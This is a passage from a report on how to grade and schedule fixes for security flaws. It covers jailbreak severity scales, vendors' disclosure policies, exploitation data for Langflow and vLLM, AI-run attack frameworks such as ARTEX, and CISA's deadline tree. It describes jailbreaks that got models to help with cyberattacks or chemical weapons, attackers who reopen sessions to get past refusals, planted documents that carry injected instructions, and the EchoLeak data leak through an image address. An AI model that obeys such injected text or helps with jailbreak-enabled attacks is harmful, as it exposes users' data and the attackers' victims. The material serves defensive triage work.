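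A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. This is the most useful criticism for a triager, whoever was right about severity, because a developer can start work on a fix while still disputing the rating.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic began the work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

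An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
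| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the sum into a level. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because if most of it is wrong and only an expert could pick out the part that works, the attacker is still supplying the expertise.

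The resulting level is a floor. The assessor may raise it but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it, and allows others:

- One output is dangerous enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to mitigate the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other open findings into something materially worse.

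The floor stops a developer from discounting an inconvenient final result, but it doesn't constrain the scores used to calculate that result. A developer that wants a low grade can get one by arguing that the capability gain is zero.

Adding the axes together also mixes severity with exploitability. Capability gain and breadth measure severity in the strict sense, while ease of weaponization and discoverability are closer to exploitability. A jailbreak that helps attackers slightly but is public and easy to use can therefore reach the same level as one that helps them a great deal but is secret and hard to use. The combined score may be fine for deciding how fast to respond but, as with AIVSS, a team that estimates likelihood separately should keep the components separate.

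### Why the same jailbreak can drop to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used in Java software worldwide, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated more severe because it gave attackers something new. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

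A jailbreak's grade can rise or fall over time, so it needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared the jailbreak against. Discoverability is zero while a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret and reaches its maximum once somebody posts it online. A team may have to raise the grade on the day the jailbreak leaks and lower it six months later, when ordinary tools offer the same capability.

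The comparison includes other companies' models, so if one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are graded as less severe. This correctly measures how much danger a single jailbreak adds, but it also lets each developer excuse its own failures by pointing to the others.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension would have scored CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Officials would presumably have scored the capability gain higher. The scale would at least have narrowed the dispute to whether other available tools can do the same, which both sides could test. But it also makes Anthropic's main argument from June the only criterion that can end the scoring, which a sceptical official might not accept.

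### Rival scales and the Frontier Model Forum

While Fable 5 was still offline, the Washington think tank CNAS proposed in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government grade jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and rate it on four axes. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, which matters more as companies give agents longer tasks.

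CNAS also wants the response to match the rating, from patching the jailbreak, to limiting access to identity-verified users, to cutting off the public. Government testers would be more independent of the developer than its own staff are. But in June, part of the government was a party to the dispute, so the testers would also need some independence from the rest of the administration.

Neither scale accounts for what the jailbroken model can reach in a particular product. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out this gap in Anthropic's draft. Its author expects that companies deploying models will have to adjust the scores themselves and that most won't, as happened with CVSS. He would like an independent body to take over the work and suggests OWASP's AIVSS project, of which he is a founding member.

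A deployer can make the adjustment without a new formula. It can treat the developer's grade as information about the model, then rate its own product by the data and tools the jailbreak would let an attacker reach. A CJS-0 jailbreak may still deserve attention if it makes the deployer's agent ignore a refund limit.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings AI developers together to work on safety and security, proposed its own scale. Its executive director told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The proposed CVSS-style system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026). Those criteria closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

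The Forum's backing could matter more than any change to the axes, because its members include OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic did not name among its drafting partners. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the Chinese developers are not members. Members do not necessarily use the Forum's scale, so a customer should ask its model supplier whether it grades reports by that scale and how soon it must act at each level.

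Anthropic's one promise about timing covers the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. Anthropic will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, so a slow or lenient grade delays the response. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### Developers grade their own failures

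The company whose model was jailbroken usually grades the severity itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object that developers often grade reports by rubrics they don't publish, and that these rubrics differ so much that a report rated top-severity at one company might be rated very low at another. Developers also like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to underrate successful jailbreaks.

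Secrecy makes the grades hard to challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are resolved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is justified, because criminals could use a jailbreak that became public before it was fixed. But they object to agreements that never expire and may stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

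Much of their evidence on how developers treat reports is first-hand. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and the article says developers listen but contest severity and set their own timetable for fixes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. These experiences don't establish how often developers grade severity too low. Outsiders can hardly measure that while the rubrics and reports are secret, which is part of the complaint.

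Reporters also have an incentive to overstate severity, because a higher grade brings a bigger bounty and more attention. People who report ordinary software flaws often exaggerate them. A developer that lowers a report's grade may therefore be right. A published rubric would help with this too, because the developer could point to the criterion the report failed to meet.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure after the suspension, because the programme for weapons jailbreaks remains closed even though the stakes there are at least as high.

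### Why many developers refuse jailbreak reports

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme. Piao and colleagues quote two of its reasons, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible". Google has also said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, which doesn't suit a disclosure programme. It asks people to use the feedback tools inside its products instead.

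The first reason follows the usual security rule that a vulnerability must let someone harm another person's data or system. This works well when a user makes a chatbot swear, but not when the chatbot helps with a weapon or a cyberattack, because the victims may never have used it. Microsoft, by comparison, investigates some reports of harmful content but doesn't rate their severity.

Google is right that nobody can close off every jailbreak. But Anthropic largely blocked one reported technique in under three weeks, though the fix caused more false alarms for programmers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some defences can stop a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A developer that gets thousands of reports could reasonably decline to do this for each one, which is an argument for grading reports rather than refusing them all.

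Google's feedback tools are a poor substitute for a reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method behind it or track the report, and gets no acknowledgement. Without the method, a triager at Google would receive a single bad answer and have no way to reproduce it.

Other companies give similar reasons for excluding AI flaws. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that some problems "cannot be fixed directly", Meta's that some "cannot consistently be reproduced", and Amazon's that some have "no clear application security impact". Across the policies they read, the most common reason was a lack of demonstrable impact (eight exclusions), followed by expected behaviour (seven), poor reproducibility (five), low risk (four) and the impossibility of a patch (two).

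### What the vendors' policies cover

To see how common these exclusions are, Piao and colleagues collected 168 disclosure policies from vendors on the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They coded every passage about AI in the 48 policies that mentioned it. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

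The 27% figure for policies that accept jailbreaks comes from a very small sample. Only 11 policies in the industry mentioned jailbreaks at all, of which 3 accepted them and 8 ruled them out.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Missing or faulty authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
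| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that look like ordinary security problems or put their own intellectual property at risk. They are less likely to accept reports of harmful model output. Yet Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of 1,130 AI incidents and found that most incidents involved unsafe content. The database probably overstates that share, because it depends on what journalists, users and researchers submit, and offensive output is easier to notice than a quiet data leak.

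The policies can't show how companies treat the reports they receive. Eight vendors had no formal programme for AI flaws but offered another way to report them, and a company that excludes jailbreaks from its bounties may still fix a serious one. The data also stop in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber programme. Even so, only four vendors had published a severity framework specific to AI, so most researchers had no way to predict or check a grade.

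Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could still overrule the expert, but its leadership would have to approve the decision and the case would count in published statistics. Later, a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC would collect reports, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected developer at once. The researchers who ran the study of reporting systems released an open-source tool, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. It already passes reports into CERT/CC's process, but developers can choose whether to engage.

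## How likely is an attack, and how soon?

Attackers appear to leave most published flaws alone. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 CVEs with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those months. A rule of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more can cover over half of all CVEs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, so severity alone is a poor guide to what attackers will use. For a flaw with a CVE, a team can look up a forecast of exploitation in EPSS and a record of attacks in KEV, but most flaws in its own agents have neither, so it has to work from its own tests.

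### What EPSS predicts

According to Cyberwarzone's *What is EPSS?*, EPSS draws on records of past attacks, details of the flaw such as the product and publication date, and signs that exploit code is available. Splunk's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* puts the number of variables at more than 1,100, though that figure probably describes an older version. If the model is well calibrated, then within the next 30 days attackers will try to exploit about 50 of every 1,000 flaws it scores at 0.05.

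Version 5 of EPSS, released in June 2026, scores all 318,000-plus published CVEs. Empirical Security, which trains the model and sells support for it, tested how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. A team that relies on EPSS alone will still miss some attacks.

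The score covers only the next 30 days, so the chance of an attack is higher if a fix is delayed for longer. If a flaw scores 0.10 and its monthly risk stays the same, the chance of an attack is 27% over three months and 47% over six. The score changes as new evidence arrives, so a team that postpones a fix should keep checking the score.

EPSS also estimates the chance of an attack on anyone, anywhere. It doesn't account for whether a particular company's server is reachable from the internet or whether the company uses the vulnerable feature. And there is little data on a new flaw, because nobody has yet recorded attacks or published exploit code.

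### What KEV misses

A KEV listing is much stronger evidence than a high EPSS score, because somebody has already attacked the flaw. SC Media reports that CISA says it adds a flaw within 24 hours of receiving evidence of exploitation. CISA also buys threat intelligence, including detections from honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract attackers. But CISA can list only flaws that it learns have been attacked, and the first victims are attacked before the listing appears.

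Many exploited flaws reach CISA's KEV catalogue late or never. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, which recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 CVEs in Garrity's count in the first half of 2026. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 exploited flaws in the same six months, against 82 in KEV. Both companies sell exploitation data and benefit from pointing out the gap, and their totals differ by a factor of two. Still, the decoy evidence is hard to dismiss because it recorded actual attacks.

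A KEV listing should therefore move a finding up the queue, and for US federal agencies it also helps set the deadline. But the lack of a listing is a poor reason to give a finding lower priority.

### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Its servers often hold keys to AI services, cloud accounts and databases, so an attacker who breaks into a server can get into those systems too.

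Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that attackers tried to exploit a flaw in Langflow within 20 hours of its disclosure. The function that let people build public workflows without logging in also accepted Python code in the request and ran it on the server without a sandbox. The developers published their advisory on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Sysdig put vulnerable decoys online within hours, and the first attack reached them at 16:04 the next day. Nobody had published exploit code, but the advisory gave attackers enough information to write their own because it named the vulnerable function and explained how the injection worked.

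The first four addresses to attack sent the same code and probably belonged to one operator with a scanner. Two more, which shared a server, went further and searched for passwords and keys. So the six addresses that Sysdig saw in 48 hours may have belonged to only two attackers. The 20 hours is an upper limit on the time to the first attack, since somebody could have attacked a real server before the decoys.

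When Sysdig published its account on 19 March, CISA had not yet listed the flaw in KEV. Other Langflow flaws took weeks or months to get there:

- CVE-2025-3248 lets anyone who can reach the server run code without logging in. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) gives its publication date as 7 April 2025 and its KEV date as 5 May, 28 days later.
- CVE-2025-34291 can give an attacker full control of the system. Researchers disclosed it on 5 December 2025, according to Gridinsoft's *Langflow CVE-2025-34291*, and CISA listed it on 21 May 2026, 167 days later. The Hacker News (2026) gives its CVSS score as 9.4.
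- CVE-2026-9198, another way to run code without logging in, entered KEV in early August 2026, ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports.

These dates show when CISA had enough evidence, and the attacks may have started much earlier.

Attacks on a Langflow flaw can take longer than a day to appear. CVE-2026-33497 lets an outsider read files on the server, including the key that signs login tokens. A scanner template for it became public on 13 July 2026, but CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates the first observed attempt to 19 August. By the end of that month, attempts had come from 275 addresses. CrowdSec only began looking for this attack on 3 August, so it would have missed any attempts before then. The flaw was not in KEV on 27 August, though six other Langflow CVEs were.

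Garrity also reports that attackers used two more Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, to break into servers, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. Neither was in KEV when he wrote. By 1 September, attackers were also exploiting CVE-2026-0768, according to Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further attempts in October. Langflow 1.13.0 fixed two more critical flaws in November, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

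Given this record, a company that exposes Langflow to the internet should assume that attackers will try any new flaw that needs no login, whatever its EPSS score on the first day. The same caution is reasonable for similar tools. Garrity counted 28 exploited CVEs in AI products in the first half of the year, and in September CISA added a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different models, to its list of exploited flaws, as eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports.

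### How long from disclosure to attack?

Published figures for the time to exploitation range from minus seven days to several months, mostly because they measure different things.

The negative figure comes from Google's threat intelligence group, which measures the average time from a patch's release to the first attack. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. This average is sensitive to flaws that attackers used in secret for a long time, so it is a poor guide to how long a team has to fix a flaw that its own testers have just found.

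VulnCheck instead measures from the day the CVE was published to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which looks as if attackers have sped up. The full spread, from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives a different impression:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
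|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

In 2025, attackers exploited 38% of these flaws within a month of publication, compared with 39% in the first half of 2026. The median fell largely because fewer very old flaws came under attack for the first time. The same-day share hasn't risen steadily either, since it was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

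Sysdig cites a far more alarming figure from a project called Zero Day Clock, which found that the median time to exploit a flaw fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Sysdig doesn't explain how the project groups flaws. If it groups them by year of disclosure, attacks on recent flaws will look faster than they really are, because the slow ones haven't happened yet.

All of these figures cover only flaws that were exploited. Based on Garrity's numbers, roughly one CVE in 200 is known to be exploited within a month of publication. That average includes many obscure products, and serious flaws are exploited more often. Rapid7 (2026) confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed flaws with CVSS scores of 7 or higher in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier.

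The spread in time to attack is more useful for scheduling than the median. In about a quarter of cases, the attack came too early for any normal patching schedule to have helped, but a flaw that has gone unattacked for two years can still be exploited.

### AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack largely by itself. Developers originally built these programs for authorised security testing. The most prominent is ARTEX.

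*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found the AI tools used in attacks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, at least for now. The agency saw no new kinds of weakness and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

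Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because attackers can hit many more targets without using a wider range of flaws.

The Dutch NCSC tested the AI tool ARTEX on a server running a two-month-old version of GitLab with publicly known flaws. ARTEX took over the server in about 35 minutes for roughly €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). This was a simple lab test on an isolated machine. ARTEX struggled to identify the exact GitLab version, and the 35 minutes were counted only from when the version was known.

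ARTEX was probably also behind a break-in on 21 September at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a largely volunteer group that warns organisations about security holes. The attacker used two previously unknown flaws in helpdesk software, so patching known flaws would not have been enough. The institute's monitoring raised an alert within about 15 minutes, but nobody looked at it for more than seven hours.

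The main change for triage is that it is harder to dismiss a flaw on the grounds that nobody would bother to exploit it. An attacker who pays €2 per target can afford to try obscure servers and unpromising flaws. EPSS may be slow to reflect this because it is trained on past attacks. On 1 December, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, after two AI models had beaten the hardest hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

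### From a success rate to a risk

Attackers who can keep trying at little expense matter even more for flaws in a model's behaviour, where an attack may fail many times before it works. For these flaws, the team starts its estimate of likelihood from the attack success rate in its own tests.

If a prompt injection works in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 100 in a row all fail with probability 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, for a success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts:

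Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An attacker can make 1,000 attempts by sending one email to each of 1,000 employees. A filter that cuts the success rate from 2% to 0.2% per attempt only raises the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of at least one success from 35 to 347. A script can make 347 attempts in minutes if nothing stops it.

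The success rate has to cover the whole attack. If an assistant retrieves a planted document for 10% of relevant questions and follows its instructions in 20% of those cases, the attack succeeds for 2% of relevant questions. Testers who paste the document's text straight into the prompt measure only the second step and would report 20%.

An attack that fails every test may still succeed later. If it fails in all 100 tests, its true success rate could still be nearly 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A team needs about 1,000 failures in a row to lower that upper limit to 0.3%.

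The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Several things can break that assumption:

- Some targets may always be vulnerable and others never. If the attack always works on 2% of customer accounts because of a setting, repeating it against one account chosen at random never raises the chance above 2%. Trying 100 different accounts still gives about 87%. Testers should therefore record results by target and by prompt as well as overall.
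- The system may give the same answer every time. If its settings make the output repeatable, sending an identical prompt again achieves nothing.
- The defender may react. A system that locks an account after five suspicious messages holds the chance to about 10% per account at a 2% success rate. The attacker can still open more accounts if they are free.
- The attacker may learn. Someone who rewrites the prompt after each failure will do better than the formula predicts, which is why a rate measured with a fixed list of prompts can be far too low.

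Attackers already retry like this to get past the safeguards of the models they use for hacking. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says that in the worst case "you can just start a new session and try, try again". A new session also clears the failed attempts from the conversation, so the attempts are closer to independent.

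The chance of at least one success is the right measure when the first success does most of the damage, as when an attacker steals a master password. When each success adds to the loss, the expected number of successes is more useful. A trick that gets an undeserved refund 2% of the time will produce about 20 refunds in 1,000 attempts.

### What makes an agent exploitable?

How many attempts an attacker gets, and what a success brings, depend on how the company has set up the agent. The NCSC and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada, the US and New Zealand have warned about agents with excessively broad access to data, tools and outside systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A triager can check this with four questions:

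- Can an outsider place text where the agent reads it? Emails, support forms, web pages and shared documents all count. If only employees can add text, an outsider first has to compromise or deceive one of them.
- Does the agent hold private data? This includes anything it can look up, as well as what is already in the conversation.
- Can it send data out or take actions? The route may not be obvious. In EchoLeak, the data left through the address of an image.
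- Must a user click or approve something? If not, the attack can run as often as the agent reads the attacker's text.

A data leak is possible only if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes, so changing any one answer to no stops that attack. A harmful action, such as deleting files, doesn't require private data. AIVSS already counts an agent's tools and autonomy towards severity, so here the triager should use them only to judge whether an attack can work and how often somebody could try it.

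Whether an attack needs a user's help affects how likely it is but doesn't settle the question. In the second quarter of 2026, 62% of the exploited vulnerabilities that Rapid7 tracked needed no user interaction, up from 53% a year earlier. The other 38% did need it, and attackers got it often enough to continue. A user who approves dozens of an agent's requests a day may also stop reading them.

Two agents can belong at opposite ends of the repair queue even if attacks on both succeed 2% of the time. An order-lookup chatbot takes text from any customer, and an attacker can keep trying all night. An assistant that summarises published company policies for staff reads only documents that the legal team has approved, and it has no access to private data or tools. If someone later connects that assistant to the staff mailboxes, it will read untrusted text and have access to private data, so the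 old finding will need a new rating even though the model is the same.

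## How do these factors become a deadline?

Many teams set deadlines by CVSS score because the rule is easy to automate. But the published score is the same for every company, so it doesn't account for whether attackers can reach a particular company's server. With a decision tree, the team answers questions about both the flaw and the server, and each combination of answers has a set deadline.

### How a decision tree sets a date

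In an SSVC tree, each question has a few permitted answers, and each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 possible routes. The organisation chooses the outcome of every route in advance, so it decides how much internet exposure matters once instead of for every finding.

A decision tree can also make a factor count in some situations and not in others. For example, the power of an agent's tools can count only if an outsider can reach the agent. AIVSS adds up its ten factors, so more powerful tools raise the score whether or not an outsider can reach the agent.

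Ratings with so few levels are coarse. If the only choices are partial and total control, a flaw that lets an attacker read one harmless file gets the same rating as one that lets an attacker read half the customer database. Triagers will still argue about borderline cases, but they can check the facts they disagree about.

### The four questions in BOD 26-04

On 10 June 2026 CISA used a tree of this kind to set compulsory deadlines for federal civilian agencies. Its previous directive on exploited flaws, from 2021, gave agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months to fix older ones, regardless of how dangerous each was, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanning. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack, and that agencies should concentrate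 on the riskiest flaws.

The directive asks four questions:

- *Is the system publicly exposed?* The answer is yes if untrusted people can reach it over a public network such as the internet.
- *Is the flaw in KEV?*
- *Can an attacker automate the attack?* The answer is yes if a program can reliably find targets, prepare the exploit, deliver it and set it off.
- *Does the attacker gain total or partial control?* Total control includes getting all the information on the system.

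CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE. Each agency has to answer the first itself, because exposure depends on where the agency has put the server.

The 16 outcomes below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a tool for people carrying out the directive.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
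|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not in KEV, not exposed** | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Not in KEV, exposed** | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| **In KEV, not exposed** | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| **In KEV, exposed** | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

A KEV listing shortens the deadline in every case except the one where it is already three days, where the listing adds an investigation. Total control doesn't shorten the deadline by itself. On an internal server, a flaw that nobody has exploited and attackers can't automate can be fixed at the next upgrade, even if it gives an attacker total control. If the server is exposed, total control cuts the deadline for the same flaw from 60 days to 14.

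"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away for a server that staff are reluctant to change. A company that adopts the table should add a final deadline for these fixes.

The table also leaves out what the system is for. CERT/CC's general tree covers harm to people and essential work, but CISA's four questions don't, so a flaw in a benefits system gets the same deadline as one in a canteen menu system if the technical answers match. Leaving this out makes the table quick to apply across thousands of machines, but a private company with a short list of critical systems has time to consider it.

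Agencies must start meeting the full set of deadlines on 7 December 2026. CISA has already set short deadlines for exploited flaws. When it added seven flaws to KEV on 2 September, it gave agencies until 5 September to fix five of them and until 16 September to fix those in LiteLLM and Starlette, eSecurity Planet reported. In late October it gave them until that Thursday to patch critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026).

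A company shouldn't simply copy the LiteLLM date. For an exposed server, the table allows 14 days to fix a listed flaw only if attackers can't automate the attack and would gain only partial control. The LiteLLM flaw lets someone without an account open an authenticated session by sending a made-up token. That sounds easy to script, so a company whose LiteLLM gateway is on the internet would probably have a three-day deadline.

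### When agencies must check for a break-in

Forensic triage is a quick investigation of whether an attacker has already used the flaw to get in. Patching doesn't remove an attacker who got in earlier, so the directive requires forensic triage as well as a patch in three of the 16 cases.

Published summaries differ on which three cases require an investigation. Tenable says that agencies must investigate whenever a flaw is in KEV and gives attackers total control. But in the table, such a flaw on an internal server has a 14-day deadline and needs no investigation if attackers can't automate it. A law firm's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), describes forensic triage only when all four factors are present. Agencies that followed Tenable would do some unnecessary work, while those that relied on the alert would skip the investigation in two of the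 cases that require it.

The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to KEV, whether or not the agency has noticed. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the recommended schedule:

| Hours after the KEV listing | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Checks whether the flaw requires forensic triage, calls in the response team, works out which systems may be affected, and moves discussion to channels an intruder can't read |
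| 2 to 24 | Saves evidence, starting with anything in memory that would vanish when the machine is switched off, and then applies critical patches |
| 6 to 24 | Isolates affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker |
| 24 to 48 | Searches the evidence for unauthorised access, movement to other systems, hidden ways back in and stolen data |
| 48 to 72 | Writes a report with a timeline, the findings and the next steps, and decides whether to escalate |

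The order of the second step matters most, because an engineer who patches and restarts the server straight away may wipe the only trace of the intruder. Two hours is very little time if an agency must first find out which of its machines run the software, so it needs an inventory before the listing appears.

The law firm's alert notes that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploited before the listing, or flaws with no patch. The first gap is serious because attacks often precede a listing or never lead to one, as the decoy data showed. A company with its own evidence of an attack should start counting toward the deadline as soon as it has that evidence.

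### One vLLM flaw, five deadlines

vLLM is an open-source program that many companies use to run language models on their own servers. In February 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-22778, in how it handles images. If someone sends an invalid image, the error message reveals a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random memory addresses so that attackers can't aim an exploit, and this leak cuts the number of guesses an attacker needs from 4 billion to about eight. By combining the leak with a second flaw, in an image decoder, an attacker can run code on the server.

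MITRE's CVE entry, *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), gives a CVSS score of 9.8 and includes CISA's answers from the day after publication: no known exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total control for the attacker. The flaw predates the directive, but CISA's answers can still be used in the table. The first row below assumes that the server is exposed and the flaw is not in KEV, and each later row changes one answer.

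| What changes | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 days |
| Only internal systems can reach the server | 60 days |
| Attackers can't automate the attack | 14 days |
| The attacker gains only partial control | 14 days |
| CISA adds the flaw to KEV | 3 days and forensic triage |

The CVSS score is 9.8 in every row. The partial-control row could apply to a company that has already fixed the image decoder, because an attacker would then learn a memory address but could do little with it.

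CISA lets deadlines change with the facts, so an agency that takes the server off the internet gets 57 more days. It could lose those days overnight if CISA then lists the flaw, because the internal server would also have to meet the three-day deadline and undergo forensic triage. A team that uses the longer deadline should have the upgrade tested and ready.

The answers can be doubtful. Another vLLM flaw lets a user crash the server by sending a specially made one-pixel image, if the server runs a model that uses a component called Idefics3. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026), CISA rated the flaw as not automatable and its technical impact as partial, which gives a company 60 days to fix an exposed server. Sending the image is trivial to script, but automation also has to include finding targets, and CISA may have thought that attackers would struggle to find servers running that kind of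 model. If the company decides that attackers could try every vLLM server, the deadline falls to 14 days.

### FedRAMP's rules for cloud providers

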